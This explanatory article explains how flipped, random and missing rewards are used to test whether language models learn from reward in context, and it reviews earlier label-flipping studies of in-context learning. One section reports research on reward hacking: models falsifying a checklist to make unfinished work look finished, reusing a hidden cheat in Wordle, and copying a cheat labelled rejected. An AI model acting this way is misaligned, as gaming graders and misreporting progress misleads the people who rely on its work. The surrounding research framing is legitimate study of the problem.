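# Flipped and randomized rewards as tests of whether language models learn from reward in context

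## What would it mean for a language model to learn from reward in context?

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is improvement by a language model that comes from seeing its own past attempts at a task and the score each one earned, while its weights stay fixed. Usually, an experimenter asks the model for an attempt, scores it, adds the attempt and its score to the next prompt, and repeats. The model's performance often improves over the rounds, but researchers disagree about how much this depends on the scores it sees. To test this, they invert those scores, replace them with random numbers or delete them, and check whether the model still improves.

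### Context and in-context learning

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to follow. Its behaviour depends partly on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed once the model is in use. It also depends on the context, the text the model receives before it answers, such as instructions, documents, examples and earlier parts of a conversation. Changing the context can change the model's behaviour considerably without changing its weights, but the effect lasts only as long as the model has that context.

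In-context learning (ICL) relies on this. The prompt contains some worked examples, usually inputs with their labels, and the model does better on a new input than it would have without them. A made-up prompt for sorting bank customers' questions might look like this:

```
Query: My new card still hasn't come.
Intent: card arrival

Query: Why did the cash machine charge me a fee?
Intent: cash withdrawal charge

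Query: How do I pick a different PIN?
Intent:
```

The model should continue with something like "change pin". ICL became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Tom Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3. They compared prompts with an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. They also plotted accuracy against the number of examples, and put "learning" in quotation marks when describing the curves because the model's weights had not changed.

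The quotation marks were prudent, because ordinary English suggests the answer "change pin", and a capable model might well give it with no examples. A model's prior is what it would do or believe from training alone, before reading the context. Accuracy goes up whether the examples supply a rule that the prior lacks or only show that the answer should be a short phrase in lower case.

### Reinforcement learning, with and without new weights

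Supervised learning provides the right answer for every training example. Reinforcement learning (RL) provides only a reward, a number that grades what the learner did without revealing what it ought to have done, so the learner has to find good behaviour by trial and error. An episode is one attempt at a task, from prompt to reward. The trajectory, written τ, is the record of what the learner did in that episode, leaving out the reward. The learner's policy, π, assigns a probability to each action it could take in each situation. The goal is a policy with the highest possible expected reward, meaning the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce:

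J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here θ stands for the weights and R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory.

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) treats a programming problem as an episode with a single action. The model reads the problem and writes a complete program, and its reward is the fraction of unit tests the program passes. The paper also uses ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary-school science, where an episode consists of many actions, such as walking to the kitchen or picking up a fork, and the model receives rewards along the way as it makes progress.

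Ordinary RL raises J by changing the weights. One classic method, the policy gradient, samples a trajectory, compares its reward with a baseline b such as the recent average, and then makes the adjustment

θ ← θ + α · (R(τ) − b) · ∇ log π(τ; θ)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make τ more likely, and α sets the step size. The update makes trajectories that beat the baseline more probable and those that fell short less probable. Flipping all the rewards gives the best trajectories the worst scores, so the bracket changes sign and the same procedure pushes the policy towards its worst behaviour. Tests with false rewards check for this dependence on the sign.

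ICRL is supposed to get a similar improvement without changing θ. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the term to work by Michael Laskin and colleagues in 2023. Much of the early research used networks trained for this purpose, for instance on records of other RL programs gradually improving at a task. An off-the-shelf language model has had no such training, so it is more surprising if it improves from reward, and other explanations for the improvement deserve a closer look.

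For a language model the set-up is as follows. At episode t the model receives the task, q, and a list of what happened before:

Cₜ = ((τ₁, r₁), (τ₂, r₂), …, (τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁))

It then samples a new attempt from π(· | q, Cₜ; θ). The list grows, but θ does not change. If the list holds only raw attempts and rewards, with no summaries or written lessons, Kwon and colleagues call the procedure direct ICRL. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) uses "ICRL" more broadly, for a method in which the model also writes a reflection on each low-scoring attempt and keeps it in the context. A written reflection can carry far more information than a numerical reward, so the reward's effect is easier to isolate in direct ICRL.

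A direct ICRL prompt at the fourth episode might read:

```
Task: complete the function leap(year), which returns
True for leap years and False for other years.

Trajectory: return year % 4 == 0
Reward: 0.75

Trajectory: return year % 100 == 0
Reward: 0.50

Trajectory: return year % 4 != 0
Reward: 0.25

Write a new solution.
```

The rewards are the pass rates on four test years: 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000. (No one would run the experiment on leap years, because any current model would write the correct function from its prior at the first attempt.)

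Real prompts vary in ways that may matter. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put the word "Reward" before each number and add an instruction. In one version, the instruction alternates between asking for something unlike all earlier attempts and asking for a higher reward. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) replace the number with a sentence stating whether the earlier answer was right. They also pose a new question in every episode, so the model has to apply something from earlier questions to the new one. In the experiments by Song's and Kwon's teams, the task stays the same, so the model can reuse an old answer.

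### Four explanations of a rising score

The improvements can be large. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 possible intents, Monea and colleagues saw the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, climb from 6.2% to 72.2%. On the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, Song and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts each. Both teams conclude that the models were doing reinforcement learning in context. At least three other things could push a score curve up, and all three should go on doing so when the scores in the prompt are false. (In all of these tests the experimenter goes on grading new attempts honestly, and falsifies only the scores that appear in the prompt.)

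If the model follows the reward, it shifts probability towards attempts like the one that scored 0.75 and away from attempts like the one that scored 0.25. When the scores are flipped, `year % 4 != 0` gets the 0.75, so the model should shift towards the worst of its three attempts. Kwon and colleagues write that performance under flipped rewards should then fall to the level of a model that sees no past attempts, or below it. Random scores should give the model nothing to follow.

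A model could learn from reward in context and still not match these predictions, because a capable model might infer from the code that the scores are wrong and discount them. Language models also sometimes improve under random rewards even when RL does change their weights, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tries to explain. Improvement on random scores therefore doesn't show that a model is doing something other than RL, so flipped rewards are the stricter test.

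The main rival explanation is imitation, in which the model copies or edits its earlier attempts regardless of their scores. This can help even when those attempts are mediocre, because the model can use them as drafts. For example, a programmer given `year % 4 == 0` as a leap-year test can add the exception for century years without seeing a grade. If imitation explains the curve, flipping, randomizing or deleting the scores should hardly change it, and the new attempts should resemble both the good and the bad earlier ones.

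However, reward can also affect performance through a process outside the model. In the best-performing methods of Monea and colleagues, a program discards the failed episodes before the model sees them. A model that only copied from its context would improve, because only successes would be left to copy. If the experimenter flipped the rewards before this filtering, the context would fill with failures and the same model would get worse. It would then seem sensitive to reward even though it never used the reward field.

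Past attempts might also help just by making the task clearer, which Monea and colleagues call the domain effect. Their prompts do not list the 77 intents, so even a wrong earlier answer gives the model some idea of what an answer looks like. If attempts help in this way, false or missing scores should do no harm. Imitation would have the same result, so altering the scores cannot distinguish the two explanations, and one has to look at the attempts themselves. Imitation leaves traces of particular earlier attempts in the new ones, whereas clarification need not. The benefit of clarification should also level off early, since a few attempts are enough to show the format.

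The last possibility is luck. If a model succeeds on a problem with probability p at each try, and the tries are independent, it will succeed at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A plot of the best score so far can never go down, and it will rise even if the model uses nothing in its context. Giving the model false scores or removing the past attempts would make no difference. A flat average score per attempt would show that the rise came from luck.

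The Game of 24 results show how much a model can gain from luck over repeated tries. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the problems when it had a single try with a standard step-by-step prompt. If every problem had a 6% chance of being solved on each try, 50 tries would solve about 95% of them, which is more than ICRL achieved. When Song and colleagues sampled repeatedly without any history and used the answer key to pick out correct answers, the model solved only 49%, probably because some problems are much harder than others and nearly hopeless however often it tries. The gap between 49% and ICRL's 90% is good evidence that the context helped, but it doesn't show whether the scores, the earlier attempts or the clearer task made the difference.

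Several explanations can be true at once. A model could mostly copy its history while slightly favoring entries with better scores, so it is more useful to ask how much of the gain depends on the scores than whether any of it does. If a model improved from 40% to 60% with true scores and from 40% to 55% with random ones, correct scores would account for 5 of the 20 percentage points gained. Whether the other 15 count as reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition, since Moeini and colleagues define RL broadly enough to include learning by imitation.

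### Why the cause matters

Whether a model learns from reward in context matters for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A model that responds to reward values can come to exploit a faulty reward within a single context, without any further training. A model that instead copies its history can repeat its mistakes and cheats even after they have scored badly.

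There is some evidence for both dangers. McKee-Reid and colleagues gave models a task in which a high reward required falsifying a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The model gpt-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 independent tries, but it did in 2% of runs in which it could see its rewards and reflect on them. On copying, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum and planted wrong totals in the record of their earlier answers. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors, although models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

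It is often hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it repeats an action because the action was rewarded or because the action is in its context. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that models playing a series of Wordle games with a hidden way to find the solution almost always cheated again once they had cheated. Either explanation fits, since the cheat had won and was also in the context. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated the two by showing coding agents an identical cheat and changing only the verdict on it. Because the cheat was a teammate's and the verdict was a word, this experiment is related to direct ICRL but is not an instance of it. Nearly all the agents copied the cheat when it was labelled accepted, and most still copied it when it was labelled rejected.

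## How do flipped, random and missing rewards separate the explanations?

To separate the effect of reward from copying and luck, Kwon and colleagues compare five conditions: true rewards, flipped rewards, random rewards, a trajectory-only condition (the attempts without any reward field) and no memory. Performance with no memory shows what repeated sampling achieves. The gap between no memory and trajectory-only measures how much the attempts contribute, and the gap between trajectory-only and true rewards measures how much the scores add. The flipped and random rewards test whether the scores have to be correct to have that effect.

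The trajectory-only condition is important but easy to leave out. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier et al., 2026) compared an agent that received the results of its biology experiments with a zero-shot baseline. That comparison alone can't show whether the results helped, because the agent also gains a list of its past experiments.

### Changes to the reward field

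Suppose the memory holds five programs, A to E, which pass 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 of their unit tests. The table gives the score shown beside each program after each change. The rows for the random draw, the shuffle and the partial flip each give one possible outcome.

| Change | A | B | C | D | E | Top score on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true rewards) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | E |
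| Flip | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | A |
| Random draw | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | D |
| Shuffle | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | B |
| All zeros | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| Deletion | – | – | – | – | – | none |
| Partial flip | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | E |
| Flip of one target (E) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | D |
| Change of wording | failure | partial failure | partial success | success | success | D and E |

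A flip replaces each reward r with

r′ = r_max − r + r_min

Pass rates run from 0 to 1, so here r′ = 1 − r. The flip reverses the order of the programs and preserves the distances between them. It loses no information, so a model that worked out that the scale was reversed could still rank all five programs correctly. But the flip also lowers the average score from 0.6 to 0.4, and no program scores 1.0 any more, so a model that reacted only to the overall level of the scores might behave differently. Mirroring the scores within the range found in the memory, 0.2 to 1.0, avoids this problem because it keeps the same five scores and reverses their order.

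For random rewards, Kwon and colleagues draw each score from the rewards that occurred in the experiment, which keeps the values plausible. The random scores are unrelated to quality only on average. With n attempts, their correlation with the true scores has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five attempts. A single set of random scores can easily come out close to the true scores or close to a full flip, so the experimenter needs many sets.

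A shuffle reassigns the existing scores among the attempts. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, do this with laboratory results, pairing each candidate gene or molecule with the outcome of another. The candidates and outcomes stay the same, and only their pairing changes. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) calls a similar control "placebo" feedback. The template, number of rounds and history length match the real feedback, but the contents are randomly reassigned.

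Shuffling the scores also changes their order in the prompt, and models can be sensitive to order. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with a second rearrangement that moves each attempt together with its score. Both rearrangements put the scores in the same order, so any difference between them must come from the pairing. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, swapping the scores changed the model's choices, but moving intact pairs did not.

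Setting every score to zero and deleting the scores both remove the contrast between attempts, but zeros still indicate that every attempt so far has failed. A model that believed them would try something new. Deletion gives no information about quality, but it shortens the prompt and may require changes to any instruction that mentions rewards. Song and colleagues tried both. Their version without rewards also drops the instruction to seek higher ones, so if performance drops, either the missing scores or the different instruction could be the reason.

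In a partial flip, the experimenter inverts each reward with probability p. Suppose the rewards are binary, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. A reward r then appears unchanged with probability 1 − p and as 1 − r with probability p, so on average the model sees

E[r′ | r] = (1 − p)r + p(1 − r) = p + (1 − 2p)r

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The constant p does not vary with r and contributes nothing to it, which leaves

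Cov(r′, r) = (1 − 2p) · Var(r)

At a flip probability of p = 0.1, the scores retain 80% of their original covariance with the truth. At p = 0.5 the covariance is zero, as with random rewards, and at p = 1, a full flip, it has its original size but the opposite sign. The 10% noise that Monea and colleagues tried is therefore mild, and a model that still learns under it might fail under a full flip.

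The 80% figure can make the scores look more reliable than they are when successes are rare. If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, then with 10% noise, 90 of the successes keep their label, but 90 of the 900 failures are also labeled successes, so half of the apparent successes are failures.

Flipping the score of a single attempt is a more sensitive test. Kwon and colleagues flip the score of either the best or the worst program in the memory, leave the other scores true, and count how often the model writes that program again. This count can show an effect on one program even if the effect is too small to change the average pass rate.

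Replacing reward numbers with words keeps the rewards true but loses some detail. Kwon and colleagues divide the reward range into four equal bands and replace each number with one of four phrases, from "failure" to "success". Program D fails a fifth of its tests but still counts as a success, as E does. The change is most useful when combined with a flip. If flipping the words hurts performance more than flipping the numbers, the model was probably getting less information from the numbers.

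### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows what three idealized models would do with programs A to E in their context: a reward-follower that weighs each attempt by its score, an imitator, and a repeated sampler that relies only on chance.

| Reward field | Reward-follower | Imitator | Repeated sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Writes programs like E and improves | Writes variations on all five, and improves if they are useful drafts | Performs as it would with no memory |
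| Flip | Writes programs like A, and falls to the no-memory level or below | Same as with true rewards | Same |
| Random draw or shuffle | Follows whichever program has a high score, with no gain from the scores on average | Same | Same |
| All zeros | Avoids all five and tries something new | Same | Same |
| Deletion | Has nothing to follow | Same | Same |
| 10% partial flip | Improves, but somewhat less | Same | Same |
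| Flip of E alone | Writes E less often and D more often | Writes E as often as before | Writes E as often as with no memory |
| Change of wording | Improves, but has no reason to prefer E to D | Same | Same |

Changing the rewards cannot separate the imitator from the repeated sampler, so the experimenter needs the no-memory condition to tell them apart. That condition also gives a baseline for copying, because a model will write some of the stored programs without having seen them. The table has no column for a model that only gains a clearer idea of the task, because its results would match the imitator's.

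The repeated sampler is also a fair baseline for the others if it gets as many attempts as they do. A condition with feedback and fifty attempts will look good beside a baseline with ten, even if the feedback doesn't help.

### How the comparison can go wrong

In an accumulating-memory test, each condition builds up its own memory. If flipped rewards lead a model to write a bad program in the third episode, that program goes into the context, and the model may copy it in the fourth whether or not it uses the scores. By the tenth episode, the conditions differ in their attempts as well as their rewards, and a small initial effect may have grown or faded. A fixed-memory test prevents this by using the same attempts in every condition. Kwon and colleagues sample five attempts at each task without any memory, then present those five with true, flipped, random or no rewards. This isolates the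 immediate effect of the scores, but it doesn't measure improvement over many rounds, which is what makes ICRL interesting. An effect too small to detect in one round could still add up over fifty.

A filter that discards failed attempts can make an imitator seem sensitive to reward, but only if the rewards are flipped before filtering. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps C, D and E under true rewards, but A and B if the rewards are flipped first. If the flip comes after the filter, the context still holds the three best programs, now with scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, and an imitator will do as well as it does with true rewards. Monea and colleagues invert the rewards in a memory that keeps both successes and failures, so the right baseline for their inverted condition is the unfiltered memory with true rewards. Comparing it with their filtered method would mix the effect of the flip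 with the effect of the filter.

Some tasks can't test how the model responds to contrast between rewards. If all five attempts pass every test, shuffling the scores changes nothing, and flipping them turns five perfect scores into five zeros without favouring any attempt over another. This happens often when a task is very easy or very hard for the model. With binary rewards and a success rate q, five independent attempts all earn the same reward with probability q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵, which is about 6% when q is 0.5 but 59% when q is 0.9. Including many such tasks in an average pulls the measured effect of reward towards zero, so it helps to report the tasks with mixed rewards separately.

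Curves of the best result so far are misleading because they can never fall and because they hide differences between conditions, which all drift towards the same ceiling. For example, a repeated sampler that writes A, B, C, D and E with equal probability has an average score that stays at 0.6, but its best score so far averages 0.92 after five tries and 0.98 after ten. More varied attempts also score better on this measure. If a column of zeros makes a model's attempts more erratic, its best result may improve while its typical result gets worse. Song and colleagues plot their main comparison of altered prompts in this way, and put the curves for individual attempts in an appendix.

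Random variation in the model's output can look like sensitivity to reward. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail version of the shuffle, in which an agent passes only if its selections change when the experimenter permutes the feedback. But a model may make different selections when given the same prompt twice. Xu and colleagues therefore run every prompt twice and subtract the disagreement within conditions from the disagreement between them. If true and shuffled scores lead to different choices 35% of the time, and identical prompts do so 30% of the time, only 5 percentage points are attributable to the shuffle. They separately measure whether the new choices are worse, since choices can change without performance dropping.

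The opposite mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as "no effect". Suppose an experimenter compares true and random rewards on 40 tasks, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.22. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the average. If the memory raises the pass rate by 0.10 in total, correct scores could supply 0.07 of that even when the observed difference is zero. The intervals that Kwon and colleagues report for their coding tasks are about this wide or a little wider, and they describe the conditions as indistinguishable without claiming that the effect is zero. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) reports that replacing a detailed report with a single score made almost no difference, but adds that its results "do not establish equivalence". To establish it, a researcher would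 have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that every difference in the interval is smaller than that.

### Why a model might sensibly ignore a false reward

Even a well-run test is hard to interpret, because a capable model may discount a score that the attempt contradicts. Such a model can look like an imitator on the flip test.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let v be the model's own estimate of an attempt's quality from reading it, and suppose the model combines this with the displayed score r′, giving the score a weight w between 0 and 1:

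judged quality = (1 − w)v + w·r′

If the model reads programs accurately, v equals the true reward r. Under a flip, r′ = 1 − r, and the judged quality becomes

(1 − w)r + w(1 − r) = w + (1 − 2w)r

The ranking of the programs stays correct as long as w is below one half. At w = 0.4, the model would rate E at 0.60 and A at 0.44. The gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.16, but E still ranks first, so a model that always built on its highest-rated program would perform exactly as well as with true rewards. It would seem to ignore the scores even though they make up 40% of its judgement. A model that chose among the programs with some randomness would do slightly worse with flipped rewards, which is one reason to take small declines seriously.

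However, if the model can't tell good attempts from bad ones by reading them, v is the same for every attempt, and the flip reverses the ranking for any w above zero. A model that relies on reward to the same degree on two tasks could therefore fail completely on one and be unharmed by the flip on the other.

Flipping the rewards may also reduce the weight the model gives them, which is what the test is meant to measure. Unit tests are normally reliable, so it makes sense to rely on a pass rate. When the context contains five programs whose scores all contradict their contents, the model has evidence that the reward field is wrong, and it may give the scores less weight than it would if they were true. A single flipped target among true scores, or light noise, provides weaker evidence of this.

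The tests therefore measure how much weight a model gives to reward relative to everything else it knows, not whether it can use reward. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a model that fails to read the reward from one that reads it but relies on its own judgement. Prior knowledge can substitute for reward, just as a close reading of the attempt can. Gupta and colleagues explain their models' insensitivity to shuffled results by what the models already knew about genes. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), which also has models choose genes to test, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only about a tenth of its advantage over random choice when the outcomes were missing. Testing whether a model can learn from reward at all requires a task whose answer can't be worked out from the attempts or the model's prior knowledge.

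## What did flipping the labels show about learning from examples?

Researchers used false labels to study ordinary in-context learning before they used false rewards to study ICRL. A model that can already tell a good film review from a bad one will label the next review correctly whether or not it learns anything from the examples in its prompt. Researchers therefore changed the labels on the examples to find out how much a model learns from them. The first results suggested the labels hardly mattered. Later studies found that changing them had large effects, especially in bigger models and with more examples.

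### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 examples of a task and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels. They tested six models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Models generally did much better with correctly labeled examples than with no examples, and almost as well with random labels as with correct ones. Most models lost between 0 and 5 percentage points with random labels, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

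The models kept much of the benefit of examples even when every label was wrong. MetaICL, a small model trained specifically for in-context learning, kept 92% of its gain in classification. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and no such training, did nearly 10% worse with wrong labels but still better than with no examples.

Since correct labels contributed so little, Min and colleagues looked for what else in the examples helped by removing other features one at a time. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted a label from the text, but by at most 2 points under the "channel" method, which instead calculates how probable the text is given each label. Showing only the texts, or only the labels, was little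 better than showing no examples. The examples apparently helped by showing what the texts were like, which answers were possible, and that an answer should follow each text. This is close to what Monea and colleagues later called the domain effect.

Min and colleagues write that their models did not learn new tasks if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the prompt, but did if it includes adapting to the format and the range of answers.

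### One review, four sets of labels

Random labels can show whether a model needs to learn from labels, but not whether it is able to. Suppose a prompt contains four labelled film reviews, and the model has to label a fifth: "I laughed all the way through."

| Labels | "Warm and funny" | "A delight" | "Dull" | "A waste of two hours" | Answer from the prior | Answer from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
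| True | positive | positive | negative | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | positive | negative | positive | negative | positive | either |
| Flipped | negative | negative | positive | positive | positive | negative |
| Meaningless | foo | foo | bar | bar | none | foo |

With true labels, the prior and the examples lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model that still answers "positive" must be relying on its prior. The same model might have learned from the examples if they had contained a rule.

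Flipped labels follow a rule as consistent as the true one, but it contradicts what the words mean. A model that still labels a good review "positive" may have failed to find the rule, or may have found it and given more weight to its prior. Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" remove that conflict, and the model can beat chance only by using the examples. It may need to learn very little from them, though, because it can use its prior to sort the reviews by sentiment and then learn from the prompt which label belongs to which group.

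### When the labels do matter

The small average loss that Min's team found hid large differences between tasks. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the share of correct labels on 17 datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracies. In their set-up, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels they corrupted, or 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On one hate-speech dataset, the difference for GPT-J was about 80 points. On most of the tasks with little or no effect, the model barely beat chance even with true labels, so it had little accuracy to lose.

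Yoo and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

effect ratio = (accuracy with true labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with true labels − accuracy with no examples)

The same calculation works for rewards. A ratio of 0.25 would mean that a quarter of the gain depends on correct scores.

Some of the disagreement with Min's team came from the choice of method. The channel method made models less sensitive to wrong labels, and so did a more detailed description of the task in the prompt. Random labels can also hurt performance by distorting how common each class appears, apart from any effect of pairing examples with the wrong labels. If most posts in a dataset are harmless, drawing labels evenly from "hate" and "not hate" makes hate speech look far more common than it is. Yoo and colleagues checked this on datasets with uneven classes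 by giving the models equal numbers of examples from each class. Sensitivity fell, but it was still 0.19 for one model and 0.31 for the other.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities that help a model in the usual case. In task recognition, the model works out which familiar task it faces and applies its prior. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. A model that only recognises the task may use the inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ in the prompt, but it makes no use of which label goes with which input:

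p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Random labels test whether a model recognizes the task, because the pairing of inputs with labels carries no information. To test learning, Pan and colleagues removed the task description and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. They randomly reassigned these labels for every test question, because models tend to associate even "0" with "negative" before seeing any examples.

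Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly the same regardless of model size or the number of examples in the prompt. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, already beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels was poor in small models but rose steeply with size. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with true ones. This improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The findings of Min's team therefore fit small models fairly well, but the gap between true and random labels widened in larger ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues later found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) that the two abilities compete during training, and that models with stronger competition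 are worse at in-context learning.

### Flipped labels and model size

Flipping the labels makes the examples contradict the model's prior. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. They graded the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flip perfectly would score close to 0%, and one that guessed would score 50%.

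With every label flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models changed much less and often stayed at or above chance. The largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, which suggests that the flipped examples offset its prior but did not get it to follow the flipped labels. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost much of their accuracy, while the largest lost little.

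Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, versions trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. This instruction tuning made the models better at learning meaningless labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest, but worse at following flipped ones. When the labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, well below chance, but no Flan-PaLM model clearly fell below 50%. Instruction tuning had improved the models' use of examples, but had strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meaning of the labels even more.

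This effect is reversible. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training included no flipped labels. A model that doesn't follow flipped labels may therefore need only a modest change in training to do so.

### What accuracy hides

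Accuracy counts only whether the model's most probable label is correct. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a good review when the examples have true labels, and 0.60 when they have random ones. It answers "positive" both times, so its accuracy is unchanged, although its confidence has dropped sharply. The log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, shows the difference:

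ln 0.95 ≈ −0.05, ln 0.60 ≈ −0.51

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the random-label test with this measure on nine tasks. They varied the number of examples from none to as many as would fit. For LLaMA-2-70B, their most capable model, random labels lowered the log likelihood on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, the average drop was 0.51. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability of the correct label fell by about 40%. The Falcon models also became less confident on SST-2, but only the largest lost much accuracy.

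Kossen and colleagues think Min's team missed this effect because it measured only accuracy and related scores, mostly used small models, and stopped at 16 examples. I find this persuasive for the larger models, though the small drop in accuracy on the original tasks was real.

They also tested a mapping that no model could have known from training. Two of the researchers asked models to identify which of them had written each of the private messages they had sent each other. All but one of the models beat chance. This is stronger evidence of task learning than the "foo" and "bar" labels provide, since the model has to learn how the two writers' messages differ as well as which label goes with each writer.

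Models of various sizes followed flipped labels more often than chance, which contradicts the claim that small models don't respond to them. However, the models remained less certain than with normal labels, and the gap stopped narrowing as examples filled the context. Telling the models about the flip helped at first but made no difference in the end. Kossen and colleagues conclude that the prior has a lasting effect that examples can't overcome, at least in the models they tested. They also found that when a prompt contained equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, models favoured whichever kind came last.

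### Newer models

These experiments used models that are now several years old. Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that examples can override a prior. However, much of that work uses small open models, and the results on flipped labels are mixed.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) argues that small models cannot learn flipped labels at all. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero across eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. But this measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

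With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 with true labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. Its accuracy would have stayed near 90% if it had ignored the flip and fallen to about 10% if it had followed the flip completely, so it ended up roughly halfway between the two, even though every prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment in the normal way. Accuracy fell as the number of flipped examples grew from one to eight, so more examples might have lowered it further. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) got a model to adopt rearranged sentiment labels, but it needed many more examples.

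Whether models learn flipped labels also depends on the task. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested learned them on some tasks, including models with little more than a billion weights and unconventional designs. By contrast, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that in-context learning "struggles severely" when "yes" and "no" are swapped in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, worked much better. In-context learning may have struggled because the model has to solve a small puzzle before it can apply the flip, which makes the rule harder to see from the examples.

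Larger models can follow changed labels closely. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B sort reports of political violence in Pakistan, using written definitions and 20 similar examples. They measured agreement with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. Swapping the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the examples alone cut agreement with the original labels from 0.81 to 0.43. When they swapped the definitions as well, agreement with the new labels reached 0.79, close to the original 0.81. Written definitions were much less effective than examples, since without examples the model followed rearranged definitions in at most a quarter of cases.

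But following the examples doesn't always require much learning. For Mistral-7B, a smaller model in the same study, choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement on the two tasks where retrieval helped most.

Copying can also dominate when the labels give the model no other useful information. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) showed small models eight animal descriptions, all labelled "cat", and then asked about a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower. With random nonsense words as labels, the models gave 42% to 67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu concludes that models retrieve an answer from the labels they have seen instead of inferring a rule. But the nonsense words followed no rule, so the result is compatible with models learning "foo" and "bar" when those labels are used consistently.

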